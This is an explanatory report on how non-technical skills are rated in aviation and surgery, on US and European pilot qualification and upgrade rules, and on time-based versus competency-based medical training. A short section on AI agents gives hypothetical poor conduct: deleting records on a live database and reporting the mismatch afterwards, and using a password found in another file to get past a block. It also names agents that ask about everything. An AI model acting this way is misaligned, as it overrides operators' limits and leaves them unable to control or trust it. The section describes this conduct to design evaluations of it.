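In the main test of NOTECHS, 105 instructor pilots from 14 European airlines watched eight short scenes, acted by current pilots in a Boeing 757 simulator, and rated the captain and first officer in each. In *Developing a method for evaluating CRM skills*, O'Connor, Hörmann and colleagues (2002) compared the instructors' ratings with reference ratings from two groups of experienced training captains. On average, 83 per cent of instructors matched the reference verdict of pass or fail for the captain, and 84 per cent did so for the first officer. On the five-point scale, their category ratings differed from the reference by about 0.6 of a point.

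Instructors agreed almost completely on the five clear scenes but disagreed widely on the three ambiguous ones, a split hidden by the averages. In one ambiguous scene, the captain, for commercial reasons, persuades the first officer to attempt a landing in an illegally strong tailwind. The reference verdict failed the captain and passed the first officer, but 46 per cent of instructors failed the first officer too. They had to judge how hard a junior pilot should push back without making the situation worse. In another, the captain gives little help to a first officer who does not know the airfield, and the scene ends before this has any consequences. Most instructors disagreed with the reference verdict on that captain.

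The experts also disagreed with each other. A group of three British Airways captains and a group of five Lufthansa captains reached the same pass-or-fail verdict in 81 per cent of cases, and all three disagreements came in the scenes that later divided the instructors. O'Connor and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the airlines' different operating procedures. The right decision can depend on an organisation's rules, so an assessor may need to know those rules before judging whether a pilot should have stopped.

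Short training may have contributed to the disagreement. The instructors had about three hours of training, and only 31 per cent had assessed non-technical skills before. Flin and colleagues recommend at least two full days for anyone who will use NOTECHS in real checks. The Edinburgh college runs a one-day course for NOTSS. *Non-technical skills for urological surgeons (NoTSUS)*, a simulation study with 62 participants, found that raters trained in NOTSS gave significantly different scores from untrained raters. According to Gittins (2024), in *The Utility of Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) as an Assessment Tool*, nobody has established how much a given amount of training improves raters' reliability.

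Medical raters find thinking harder to score than social behaviour. Gittins reports a test in which 44 surgeons rated six simulated operations. On an index from 0 (random scores) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.72 for leadership and 0.70 for communication and teamwork. It was lower for the two categories that judgment depends on most, at 0.66 for decision making and only 0.51 for situation awareness.

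ANTS has a similar weakness. In *The reliability and usability of the Anesthesiologists' Non-Technical Skills (ANTS) system*, two raters scored videos of 30 anaesthetists and residents who each handled two simulated resuscitations. The reliability coefficient was 0.683 for the total score but ranged from 0.371 to 0.670 for individual elements. Assessing capabilities, which involves judging what team members can cope with, had the lowest coefficient. These figures are rough because there were only two raters.

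The largest of these tests took place during real operations. Crossley, Marriott and colleagues (2011), in *Prospective observational study to evaluate NOTSS (Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons)*, collected 715 ratings of 85 surgical trainees during 404 operations at three teaching hospitals in Sheffield. The raters were mostly anaesthetists, scrub nurses and three trained independent assessors. The researchers then estimated how much each factor contributed to differences in scores:

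| Source of the difference | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The trainee's general ability | 30.9% |
| How strict or lenient the rater was | 27.0% |
| The rater's personal view of the particular case | 20.1% |
| The trainee's variation from case to case | 9.6% |
| The trainee's aptitude for the particular procedure | 5.4% |
| The rater's view of the type of procedure | 3.6% |
| The difficulty of the procedure | 3.4% |

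A single score therefore reflects the rater more than the trainee. A score from one rater watching one operation has a reliability of 0.35, and researchers usually want at least 0.8 for an important decision. Averaging helps because strict and lenient raters offset each other. With six raters, each watching a different operation of the same type, reliability rises to 0.82. Comparing trainees across different types of operation takes eight raters. Adding operations without adding raters helps much less, so a supervisor who has watched a resident many times cannot fully replace several independent observers.

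The trainee's aptitude for a particular procedure accounted for little of the variance. Crossley and colleagues conclude that non-technical skill, unlike technical skill, carries over between procedures. If that is right, a programme that certifies residents activity by activity could use evidence of a resident's judgment in one activity when considering them for another. But the evidence comes mostly from routine surgery. The independent assessors marked "coping with pressure" as not applicable in 46.7 per cent of their ratings, so even hundreds of observations revealed little about how some trainees would behave in a crisis.

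### Whether good technique inflates the score

A halo effect occurs when a rater's good opinion of one quality in a person raises the scores the rater gives for that person's other qualities. A surgeon with quick, neat hands may get credit for good decisions that the rater never saw. If the effect were strong enough, a separate rating of judgment would only repeat the rating of technique.

There is a sign of something similar in the pilot study. In three instances, the experts judged that a scene showed no decision making by a particular pilot and marked the category "not observed". Only 14 to 22 per cent of the instructors did the same. The others must have based their ratings on something besides decisions they had seen, possibly a general impression of the pilot. O'Connor and colleagues point out that the scenes were short and that examiners watch real crews for much longer.

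The Sheffield study reduced the problem by having supervising surgeons rate the trainees' technique while other observers filled in the NOTSS forms. The correlations between technical and non-technical scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, so each kind of score accounted for between a sixth and a third of the variation in the other. The two skills are therefore related but distinct, although the forms for rating technique also included some items on decision making. The average correlations were higher in Basehore's study of medical students, where the same preceptor rated both trust and skill. The studies measured different things, but a halo effect would produce a gap in this direction.

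A direct test would show raters the same decisions made by a skilful operator and by a clumsy one. Neither the pilot study nor the Sheffield study did this, so they cannot show how large the effect is.

Raters may also reward familiarity with local habits. In Sheffield, decision-making scores rose with years of surgical training in the UK (correlation of 0.47) but not with years of training elsewhere (−0.04). Surgeons trained abroad may have had less practice in these skills, or British raters may have failed to recognise good judgment expressed differently.

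### Whether the ratings predict results for patients

Raters can agree about behaviour that makes no difference to patients. Gittins describes an observational study at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh in which avoidable incidents were much more common when surgeons showed poor behaviours from the NOTSS list. This link is encouraging, but an observer who has just seen a surgeon cause an incident may judge the surgeon's behaviour more harshly. In other research that Gittins cites, higher NOTSS scores were associated with higher patient safety scores, but consultant surgeons gave the safety scores, so the research compared one set of opinions with another.

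Reviewers differ on how strong this evidence is. Gittins considers NOTSS a valid predictor of incidents, though too unreliable for pass-or-fail decisions. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a systematic review, classed the evidence that NOTSS agrees with an outside standard as indeterminate, because the study's results were missing. A research protocol, *Novel Assessments of Technical and Nontechnical Cardiac Surgery Quality*, cites evidence linking improvements in non-technical practice to lower operative mortality, and adds that researchers have so far concentrated on building the rating tools. The Sheffield study collected no data on whether trainees with better scores operated more safely.

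The strongest evidence on supervisors' ratings in general is discouraging. US residency programmes regularly rate their trainees on "milestones", ACGME's descriptions of growing competence in areas such as medical knowledge, patient care and professionalism. New internal medicine specialists also sit the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification examination. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2024) examined whether either measure predicted outcomes for the doctors' later patients.

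The study followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in hospital care, as they treated Medicare patients during 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019. A summary in AAHPM's *In Other News*, a publication for palliative care doctors, lists the outcomes as deaths and readmissions within 7 and 30 days, length of stay, and how often the doctor consulted a specialist. The analysis accounted for differences between hospitals, the patients' characteristics and the doctors' experience.

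Doctors' examination scores were associated with their patients' outcomes, but their overall milestone ratings were not. Becker's Hospital Review's *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths* reports that scores in the top quarter were associated with an 8 per cent lower death rate within seven days and a 9.3 per cent lower readmission rate. These are relative differences, so if 40 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die within a week, an 8 per cent lower rate would mean about 37 deaths.

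The supervisors' ratings of medical knowledge did not predict outcomes either, although an examination that tests medical knowledge did. The problem may therefore be how supervisors rate rather than what they are trying to rate. Programmes may apply different standards, or give most residents similar ratings by the end of training, which leaves little variation to compare with outcomes. A good examination question about a patient can also test whether a doctor chooses the right next step, so the result does not show that judgment is unimportant.

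ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) claims that one can draw "a straight line" from good examination results to good patient outcomes. That wording is too strong for an observational study, and the board has an interest in showing that its own examination works. A later study of more than 4,000 hospitalists found a similar association for ABIM's continuing knowledge test, which doctors take after certification. ABIM reports that the death rate was 8 per cent lower among patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter than among patients of those in the bottom quarter. The patients were treated in the two years before the doctors took the test, so the study does not show that the test predicts future results.

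A study of supervisors' ratings in surgery had a similar result. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* cites Kendrick and colleagues, who compared general surgeons' combined milestone ratings from six months before graduation with complications among their later patients and found no association. Patients' outcomes also depend on the rest of the team and on the hospital, which makes the effect of any one surgeon's judgment harder to detect.

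Supervisors' ratings do predict some things that patients notice. In the same study of patient surveys, residents with better ratings for professionalism and communication got better scores from patients during their first year of unsupervised practice, both on every question about the doctor's behaviour and communication and on the overall rating. Earlier research also linked low ratings in these areas to patient complaints. Supervisors see how a resident talks to patients every day, but rarely learn whether a particular decision prevented a death. Their ratings seem most informative about behaviour they can watch directly.

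In its report on the *JAMA* study, Medical Xpress (2024) said the researchers still considered milestone ratings valuable for tracking a resident's progress during training. A rating can help a teacher decide what a resident should work on next even if it isn't good enough for deciding who may work alone.

### What a rater would look for in an AI agent

A comparable system for AI agents would record whether the agent noticed a hazard, stopped before doing harm, asked while the answer could still change the outcome, and stayed within its instructions. Suppose an operator tells an agent to delete old records from a test database, but the agent is connected to the live customer database. The agent would show good judgment by checking the database's name before deleting anything, pausing when it does not match the request, and telling the operator exactly what is wrong. It would show poor judgment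 by deleting the records and reporting the mismatch afterwards, or by using a password found in another file to get past a block. The rater should score the log of the agent's actions, not its own account of them.

Testers would have to stage most of these hazards, since routine work seldom calls for stopping or asking. They would also need matching cases in which the agent should proceed, or an agent that asks about everything would get full marks. When a task contains no hazard, the rater should record "not observed" instead of a pass. Experienced captains often disagreed about when a first officer should have objected, so several raters should agree on the organisation's rules and then score each ambiguous case independently. The NOTECHS rule on technical consequences would suit agents badly if it required actual damage, because testers can run an agent in a copy of the database where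 a reckless deletion harms nobody. They could fail the agent for the deletion itself, and then check whether agents that pass cause fewer incidents in real work.

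## How an airline pilot becomes a captain

One examiner watching one flight cannot rate a pilot's judgment reliably, so aviation regulators also use other safeguards. US rules set minimum flying hours for each promotion, require a newly qualified pilot to fly beside a senior one, and then limit the conditions in which the pilot may fly. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets the requirements for pilots' certificates in Part 61 of its regulations and the rules for airlines in Part 121.

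### Qualifying as a first officer

A pilot needs an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest US grade, even to fly for an airline as first officer. Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR in July 2026, set the standard requirement at 1,500 flying hours and a minimum age of 23. The total must include 500 hours of cross-country flying, 100 at night and 75 on instruments. The pilot also needs 250 hours as pilot in command, the person with final authority over the flight, or doing that job under supervision. At most 100 of the 1,500 hours may come from a simulator.

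Some pilots can qualify at 21 with fewer flight hours because their structured training counts in place of some of the experience. Military pilots need 750 hours, graduates with a bachelor's degree in aviation from an approved institution need 1,000, and those with a two-year aviation degree need 1,250. They receive a restricted certificate, which lets them fly as first officer but not as captain.

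All candidates for airline work also take a course with 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in a simulator. It covers stalls, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and includes six hours on leadership, teamwork and safety culture. Candidates then take a written test, which covers decision making and judgment, and a flight test. A pilot can answer the written questions correctly and still make poor decisions in flight.

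Many civilian pilots build their flight hours by teaching in small aircraft. An instructor gets plenty of practice noticing a student's mistakes and deciding when to take the controls, but may fly for hundreds of hours without working with a second qualified pilot, flying a jet or encountering serious icing. Two pilots with 1,500 hours can therefore have had very different preparation for an airline cockpit.

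### From the simulator to passenger flights

Suppose an airline hires a graduate of an aviation degree programme with 1,000 hours of flight time. She first watches at least two flights from the observer's seat, a step that the FAA's *Pilot Professional Development* (2020) added for new recruits. She then trains on one type of jet and passes her checks on it. Next, she flies as first officer on airline flights for at least 25 hours under a check pilot, an experienced pilot authorised to assess others. In that time she must complete at least four flights, two of them at the controls.

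A simulator cannot replace this stage. Appendix H of Part 121, which CustomsMobile reproduces, allows the most advanced simulators for nearly all other pilot training and checking, but not for the supervised flights, the practice period that follows them or a captain's check on an ordinary route.

During the practice period, called consolidation, the new first officer must reach 100 hours of airline flying on the type, including her supervised hours, within 120 days of passing her check. The airline can extend the deadline to 150 days if she takes refresher training or a check pilot watches her fly and finds her still proficient. If she flies another of the airline's types before reaching 100 hours, she needs refresher training before returning to the first type. The deadline prevents an airline from training a pilot and then letting her new skills fade. An expiry date on a doctor's entrustment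 serves a similar purpose.

The check pilot leaves before consolidation ends, so the rules limit what the new first officer may do with an ordinary captain. According to the eCFR, until she has 100 hours as first officer on the type, the captain must make all takeoffs and landings at airports with special hazards, such as high terrain, and whenever visibility is three-quarters of a mile or less, the crosswind exceeds 15 knots, or snow or water on the runway could affect the aircraft. Captains can also take over in any other conditions where they think it prudent, so they still make some entrustment decisions.

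A second rule prevents an airline from pairing two newcomers by requiring at least one of the two pilots to have 75 hours of airline flying on the type. The FAA introduced both limits in 1995, along with consolidation, citing accidents.

One accident that had raised concern about crew pairing was Continental Airlines Flight 1713, which crashed on takeoff from Denver in a snowstorm in November 1987, killing 28 people. The captain had 166 hours on the DC-9, 33 of them as captain. The first officer, who was flying the takeoff, had about 36 hours on the DC-9. Ice on the wings contributed to the crash. The current pairing rule would probably permit that crew, because the captain had more than 75 hours on the type, but a separate limit would have required him to make the takeoff himself.

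### The move to captain

To become a captain, a first officer needs the unrestricted certificate and 1,000 hours of relevant experience, usually as an airline first officer. Some time in command of smaller commercial operations also counts, and military pilots can credit up to 500 hours in command of certain multi-pilot aircraft. The graduate hired with 1,000 hours will therefore have at least 2,000 if she earns all her qualifying time at the airline. US airlines generally offer captain vacancies by seniority, so they have to use the upgrade course and checks to screen out first officers who have the hours but aren't ready to command.

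The course covers the captain's procedures, leadership and command, and how to mentor a new first officer. The leadership training includes the rule against non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight. In the simulator, the candidate practises making decisions as well as flying. An instructor might give her a minor fault shortly after departure, a worried first officer and a company dispatcher who wants the flight to continue. The aircraft would be easy to handle, but she would have to establish how serious the fault is, listen to the first officer, and decide whether to continue.

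The federal rules specify how to train leadership in more detail than how to grade it. Many large US airlines use an alternative, the Advanced Qualification Program, in which examiners assess crew skills alongside technical ones during a simulated flight. At every airline, part of the assessment is on real flights. The candidate performs the captain's duties while a check pilot in the other seat remains legally in command, and an FAA inspector must observe at least one flight. She must also pass a line check, in which a check pilot watches her do the captain's job on an ordinary route, and she must repeat this check every year.

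A new captain then has full rank, with no senior pilot beside her to overrule a bad decision. But until she has 100 hours in command in that type of aircraft, section 121.652 of the regulations adds 100 feet and half a mile to her landing minimums, the lowest height and visibility at which she may continue an approach. On a common instrument approach, she must decide whether the runway is in sight at 300 feet instead of 200, and she needs a mile of visibility instead of half a mile.

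Under the higher minimums, she isn't allowed to make the closest decisions while she gains experience, and more of her flights divert to other airports. The minimums don't measure her judgment. Each of the other restrictions removes a particular combination of risks.

| Restriction | Ends when | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted certificate | The pilot meets the full age and experience requirements | Allows airline experience without command |
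| Captain must fly difficult takeoffs and landings | The first officer has 100 hours in that role on the type | Keeps the hardest handling away from a newcomer |
| No crew of two newcomers | One pilot has 75 airline hours on the type | Ensures that someone on board knows the aircraft |
| Higher landing minimums | The captain has 100 hours in command on the type | Keeps a new captain out of the worst landing weather |

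Pilots can also make up for gaps in each other's experience. A captain may fly to an airport with special hazards if either pilot has taken off and landed there in the past 12 months. But the rules can put a lot of work on a new captain, who must fly the difficult landings herself while learning to command if her first officer is also new to the type. The higher minimums then protect both of them.

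An operator could similarly restrict an AI agent when first allowing it to act alone, for instance by limiting it to small payments to a customer's usual suppliers. Crew pairing would be harder to copy because it depends on one pilot having experience the other lacks. A second agent running on the same new model version may overlook the same hazards as the first.

### Europe's route and the multi-crew licence

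European airlines can hire copilots with around 200 hours of flight training. The 1,500-hour requirement applies to the full airline transport licence, which a captain of a multi-pilot airliner must hold. European regulators accept much less experience than US regulators before the first airline job, but they expect more supervision after it. Their guidance calls for a copilot new to airliners to complete at least 100 hours or 40 flights of line flying under supervision, carrying passengers beside a training captain. The US minimum for a new jet first officer is 25 hours.

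Europe's command course is much like the American one, with simulator training, instruction in a commander's responsibilities, and a proficiency check in the captain's role. The candidate then makes at least ten flights as commander under supervision and passes a final line check. Airlines must also assess crew resource management, and many use NOTECHS or a similar system to do so. After the course, the airline must not pair the new captain with another pilot who counts as inexperienced.

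The multi-crew pilot licence relies less on flight hours than the conventional route does. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, introduced it in 2006 to train people from the start as airline copilots. Conventional students spend much of their training flying small aircraft alone or with an instructor. Students on the multi-crew course do some of that but soon move to simulators, where they learn to divide the work between two pilots.

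The course requires at least 240 hours of training, much of which can take place in simulators. It has four phases, and students must show the required competencies before moving to the next. Instructors assess communication, workload management, decision making and situation awareness, along with manual flying and use of the automation. Near the end, students normally make at least 12 takeoffs and landings in the real aircraft. They still need supervised line flying at an airline, and must meet the experience requirements for a full licence before they can command.

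Competency assessment can catch a student who has flown the hours without learning enough. But it depends on instructors agreeing about what good judgment looks like, and those in the NOTECHS trial often disagreed. It is hard to tell from accident records whether pilots who train for the licence are as safe as those who take the conventional route, because fatal airline accidents are too rare and each involves two pilots, often with different training. The FAA does not issue the licence.

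### Colgan Air 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule

Until 2013, US first officers could also start with far fewer hours, often as few as 250. The US raised the minimum after the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 on 12 February 2009. The Bombardier Q400 turboprop stalled while approaching Buffalo, New York, and hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that neither pilot had noticed the airspeed falling too low. When a device shook the control column to warn of an approaching stall, the captain pulled back on the column, although he should have lowered the nose. The NTSB named his response as the probable cause. It also blamed the crew's failure to monitor airspeed, their conversation unrelated to the flight, the captain's management of the flight, and the airline's procedures for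 choosing speeds in icing conditions.

The captain had 3,379 flying hours, about 111 of them on the Q400. The first officer had 2,244, 774 of them on the Q400. Both had well over 1,500 hours, so a 1,500-hour requirement would not have kept either pilot off that flight. The captain had also just passed the 100 hours at which higher landing minimums normally end, and the first officer had easily enough experience on the Q400 to satisfy the pairing rule.

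The captain's test results were a clearer warning. He had failed three flight tests for certificates or ratings before joining Colgan, and the airline knew about only one of them when it hired him. He then failed two more checks there, one of them for the certificate he needed to become a captain. He passed each time after further training or a repeat test. The NTSB concluded that he had never built a good foundation in instrument flying and that nobody had adequately addressed his continuing weaknesses.

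Supporters of the 1,500-hour rule can reply that Colgan hired the captain with about 600 hours. A higher minimum would have delayed his start as an airline pilot, and might have given him more time to learn or another employer more time to discover his problems. But extra hours alone would not have corrected a weakness that persisted over several years and thousands of hours.

Families of the victims campaigned for stricter rules, and Congress ordered the change in 2010. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) put it into effect, with lower hour minimums for military pilots and aviation graduates. Captains already needed 1,500 hours (FAA, *N 8900.225*), so the change extended an existing threshold to first officers. The 2010 law also led to new requirements on stall training, pilot fatigue and employment records, some of which addressed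 the causes of the Colgan crash more directly than the hours requirement did.

### Whether flying hours predict performance

The best-known evidence on new first officers comes from the Pilot Source Studies, a series by researchers at US universities with aviation programmes. In the first, *Pilot Source Study* (2010), Smith, Bjerke and colleagues used the training records of 2,156 pilots hired by six regional airlines between 2005 and 2009 to count how many needed extra training and how many did not finish. Pilots with 500 to 1,000 flight hours at hiring were among the best performers, as were flight instructors and graduates of accredited aviation programmes.

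Later work in the series compared pilots hired before and after the new rule took effect. The later recruits had more hours on average, but they needed more extra training and were less likely to complete the airline's course. This suggests that additional hours did not make new pilots easier to train. It doesn't show that the hours made them worse, because regional airlines were struggling to find recruits by then and may have accepted weaker applicants, and some trainees may have left for jobs at other airlines.

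The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, strongly supports the rule and opposes using such research to weaken it. The main objection is that the studies measure success in training, while the rule is meant to prevent accidents. A recent graduate may pass a simulator course easily because studying is still a habit, then make poor decisions in unfamiliar weather. An older pilot returning from another career may need extra lessons but have better judgment. The researchers' universities also sell aviation degrees, so they had an interest in finding that structured education could replace flight hours, though that doesn't make their data wrong.

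Studies of crashes themselves offer stronger evidence that flight hours matter. *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement in a Cohort of Professional Pilots* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2003) followed 3,306 commuter and air-taxi pilots from 1987 to 1997. Those who began with 5,000 to 9,999 hours had a 57 per cent lower risk of crashing than those with fewer than 5,000. The benefit levelled off above 10,000 hours. But the pilots were aged 45 to 54 at the start, and a pilot of that age with few hours may differ from more experienced colleagues in many other ways. The study also cannot show whether a young first officer is safer with 1,500 hours than with 750.

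The sharp fall in US airline deaths since 2010, which supporters often cite, is weaker evidence for the rule than it first appears, because US passenger airlines had no fatal crash in the four years between the Colgan accident and the start of the rule in August 2013. The airlines also improved training and safety monitoring over the same period. In its economic analysis of the rule, the FAA reported that it could not find a measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. This is only weak evidence against the rule, because a real benefit could be too small to detect among so few crashes.

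Regional airlines argue that the requirement raises the cost of becoming a pilot and rewards repetitive flying in small aircraft. In 2022 the regional airline Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy qualify at 750 hours, as military pilots can, but the FAA refused. Congress also considered counting more simulator time toward the requirement before it renewed the FAA's legal authority in 2024, but left the requirement unchanged.

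The dispute resumed in 2025, when President Trump nominated Republic's chief executive, Bryan Bedford, to lead the FAA. Democratic senators and Colgan families objected when Bedford declined at his confirmation hearing to promise to keep the 1,500-hour rule. The Senate confirmed him in July 2025. A year later, the regulations still required 1,500 hours on the standard route and capped simulator credit at 100 hours.

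## Years served or competence shown in medical training

There is a debate in medicine, as there is in aviation over flying hours, about whether trainees should advance by time served or by competence shown. A US general surgery residency has a fixed length, however fast the resident learns. Under competency-based advancement, trainees move on when assessors have enough evidence that they are ready, whether early or late. Few programmes use this approach alone. Most keep an expected length of training but let some residents finish sooner or stay longer.

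### The case for each

A longer residency gives a doctor more chances to meet rare emergencies. If a dangerous complication occurs once in 500 operations and a resident takes part in 250 operations a year, the chance of never seeing it is about 14 per cent over four years and 8 per cent over five, so even the fifth year does not guarantee that the resident will see one.

Time served is also hard to fake, whereas a resident can make an assessment easier by picking an easy case or a lenient assessor. Hospitals also rely on residents to staff their wards, so they need to know when residents will leave. In *Resident perceptions of Competency-Based Medical Education*, most Canadian residents accepted that moving residents on as soon as they were ready would not be feasible without extra clinical staff.

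The argument for using competence is that years of training alone do not guarantee ability, as *Competency-Based Education in Low Resource Settings* points out. A fixed term holds back fast learners and can let slow learners finish before they are ready. *Reimagining the Clinical Competency Committee to Enhance Education* describes Leila, an internal medicine resident who had already completed the same training abroad and practised independently for two years. Her assessors rate her above expectations, and she wonders why she must repeat all three years.

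Training can follow a schedule and still let trainees advance at different speeds. *Dismantling Fixed Time, Variable Outcome Education* proposes "advancement days" every three months, when trainees who have shown they are ready take on more responsibility or prepare for the next stage.

### Programmes that let trainees finish early

In July 2009 the University of Toronto started the first time-variable surgical residency in North America, as a pilot for some of its orthopaedic residents. The pilot divided the curriculum into 21 modules, and residents advanced by meeting the objectives of each one. They practised basic surgical skills intensively at the start, often in simulation, and staff assessed them three to five times as often as before. The programme moved entirely to the new curriculum in 2013–14.

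Frank reports in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 176*, a review of the first eight years, that most graduates finished in four years instead of five, though the American Thoracic Society writes "many" in *What Educators Are Reading*. All the graduates passed their examinations and completed further specialist training. Some residents needed extra time to reach the required standard. Frank also reports that the annual cost of simulation and teaching laboratories rose more than fifteenfold before falling by half, which is one reason other programmes might hesitate. Teaching also took up much more of the surgeons' time.

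*Eight-year outcomes of a competency-based residency training program in orthopedic surgery* (2018), the Toronto programme's own account, states that shortening training was not the goal and credits the time saved to more efficient teaching. Because Toronto changed both the teaching and the rule for graduating, its results do not show the effect of each change separately. The programme also had no data on how graduates' patients fared.

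Other programmes report similar reductions in training time. *Approaches to the Evaluation of Competency-Based Health Professions Education Implementation* (Hall, Andriole and colleagues, 2026) reviews evaluations from around the world. In the Netherlands, 30 training programmes that adopted EPAs and flexible timing shortened training by three months on average. At four US sites, Education in Pediatrics Across the Continuum let students move from medical school to paediatric residency, and then to practice or further training, when they were ready. Almost all were ready before classmates on the fixed schedule, and their later ratings and examination results were at least as good.

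A US pilot programme called Promotion in Place addresses the risk of graduating residents too early. Residents who qualify ahead of schedule graduate and then work as attendings in their own department, with full authority but among colleagues who know them. The organisers call this period "sheltered independence". At Massachusetts General Hospital, pathology residents who qualified early did no worse than those on the standard schedule on measures that included board examinations and safety reports. This suggests that graduating early did them no visible harm, but it does not show that the average resident could graduate as soon, because those who qualify early are by definition the faster learners.

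The strongest comparison in the review is a Spanish trial that assigned 13 intensive care units to competency-based or traditional training. Trainees from both groups then managed five simulated emergencies, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly. With only 13 units, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the claim that competency-based training produces better doctors.

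### Competence by Design and the burden of assessment

Canada has made the largest attempt to base promotion on competence. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada, which sets standards for specialist training, introduced Competence by Design across 67 specialties with about 13,000 trainees. In each programme, a competence committee reviews supervisors' EPA assessments and decides on promotion. The paper *Competence By Design* calls the scheme a hybrid, because residents can graduate early but the standard length of training remains.

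*Evaluating Competence by Design as a Large System Change Initiative* (Hall, Oswald and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 survey in which 70 per cent of the programme directors who replied agreed that the change was going well. Residents had more complaints. They struggled to get supervisors to complete assessments and feared that gaps in their files would hold them back. National surveys in 2021, 2023 and 2025 linked the scheme to worse wellbeing.

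*Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* cites a 2020 report by Quebec's residents' federation in which 67 per cent felt frustrated at least weekly by the scheme's paperwork and 42 per cent reported burnout. Burnout is common among residents under any system, so the second figure is weak evidence about the scheme. Residents at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia reported spending about two hours a week tracking their assessments. They also felt that pestering supervisors for forms could damage working relationships.

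The forms can also distort the evidence. A resident who needs a certain number of successful assessments has a reason to request them only after cases that went well. A busy supervisor who fills in the form that evening may remember only that nothing went wrong. The committee then sees a long run of successes that reveals little about the resident's limits. In a 2024 evaluation, Hall and colleagues describe a tendency toward "ticking boxes" and warn of gaming. In a national survey of 375 residents, some admitted to choosing clinical experiences for the forms they could complete rather than for what they could learn.

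Many programmes adopted the committees and forms but not the coaching meant to come with them. Those that already assessed residents daily adapted more easily. *Competency-Based Health Professions Education in Evolution* describes the revised scheme, CBD 2.0, which treats the number of EPA assessments as a flexible target and one source of evidence among several. This reduces the incentive to collect forms but leaves more to the committee's discretion.

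More frequent assessment can help struggling residents. In *Association of a Competency-Based Assessment System*, Ross, Binczyk and colleagues (2018) studied 458 family medicine residents in Canada, where the specialty has its own competency-based scheme. After the scheme was introduced, a smaller proportion of residents had concerns flagged on several rotations, and supervisors more often recorded discussing gaps with the resident. Other changes in those years may have contributed.

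Whether patients benefit is still unknown. By early 2023 the Royal College had completed no studies of outcomes, and Hall and colleagues' 2026 review found few such studies anywhere. At some hospitals, implementation itself failed. In *Exploring the Failed Implementation of an Entrustable Professional Activities-Based Curriculum*, Moschinski-van Treel, Bosse and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at a German children's hospital that had introduced EPAs for the first three years of training. One comment, "It's what we always asked for, and now nobody does it," became part of the paper's title.

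The American Board of Surgery has adopted EPAs but kept the fixed term. According to *An update on current EPAs in graduate medical education*, it began a two-year pilot with five EPAs in 2018. In 2023 it extended the approach to general surgery residencies nationwide, with 18 EPAs. A resident can earn more freedom in one operation sooner than in others, but still has to complete all five years. The fixed term preserves exposure to rare cases and keeps staffing predictable. But because the assessments cannot shorten training, residents may see less point in the paperwork.

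### The July effect

When training follows a calendar, trainees move up together. In US teaching hospitals, new doctors arrive around the start of July, the most experienced residents leave, and many of those in between take on more senior roles. The idea that this harms patients is called the July effect in the US and the "killing season" in Britain, where the change comes in August.

*July Effect* (Young, Ranji and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 39 studies and concluded that deaths rise and hospitals become less efficient when trainees change over at the end of the academic year. Only 6 of the 27 studies that measured deaths found an increase, but 5 of those 6 were among the 11 better-designed ones. Some of these put the increase in the risk of death at between 4.3 and 12 per cent, which means one to three more deaths per 1,000 patients if 27 would normally die. The reviewers cautioned that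 the studies varied too much to show how large the danger was.

Several early findings suggested that the sickest patients were most at risk during the changeover. One study in the review found more deaths after complex heart surgery during this period, but not after simple bypass operations. In 2013 Anupam Jena and colleagues reported higher July mortality among high-risk heart attack patients in teaching hospitals. But *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes*, a study of French intensive care units, found that mortality in the first month of a rotation rose among the less severely ill, though it did not change overall. Senior doctors may have been concentrating on the sickest patients, but the study does not establish that.

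Later, larger analyses have mostly found no July effect. For *Reassessing the July Effect*, Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues gathered 113 studies published up to December 2019, of which 92 reported no effect. Their pooled estimate put the odds of death at 1.01 times those at other times of year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.05, so a very small effect on deaths remains possible. Dropping the weaker studies raised the estimate only to 1.02, so the pattern that Young and colleagues saw in the better studies did not hold up. The team also examined 5.98 million hospital stays for seven conditions and found no July rise in readmissions.

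*July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients* (Celdir, Wehby and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 102,000 US hospital stays by people with advanced liver scarring, a group that new doctors might be expected to harm. It found no July increase in deaths, even among patients with severe complications. Stays at teaching hospitals were 3 per cent longer than expected from the comparison with non-teaching hospitals. The paper reports a figure of 19 per cent for severe cases, but its separate results for teaching and non-teaching hospitals imply only about 9. Much of the gap arose because stays became shorter at non-teaching hospitals, so new residents may not have caused it.

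Study design explains part of the disagreement. More patients die in winter, so a researcher who compares July with the rest of the year may miss a real July effect. Celdir and colleagues avoided this by comparing the change from May to July in teaching hospitals with the change over the same months in hospitals that have few or no residents. Other choices matter too. Penn Medicine's *debunking hospital lore again* mentions two studies of surgical patients, from 2006 and 2011, that reached opposite conclusions from the same data. In *The July Effect That Wasn't*, nickmark objects that most of the deaths in a well-known report of a July spike in fatal medication errors followed overdoses outside hospital, which no new resident could have caused.

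Case mix also matters, because an average over all patients can hide harm to a few. But researchers who test many small groups will find apparent increases in harm in some of them by chance, which could explain why the French and American studies found increases in different groups of patients.

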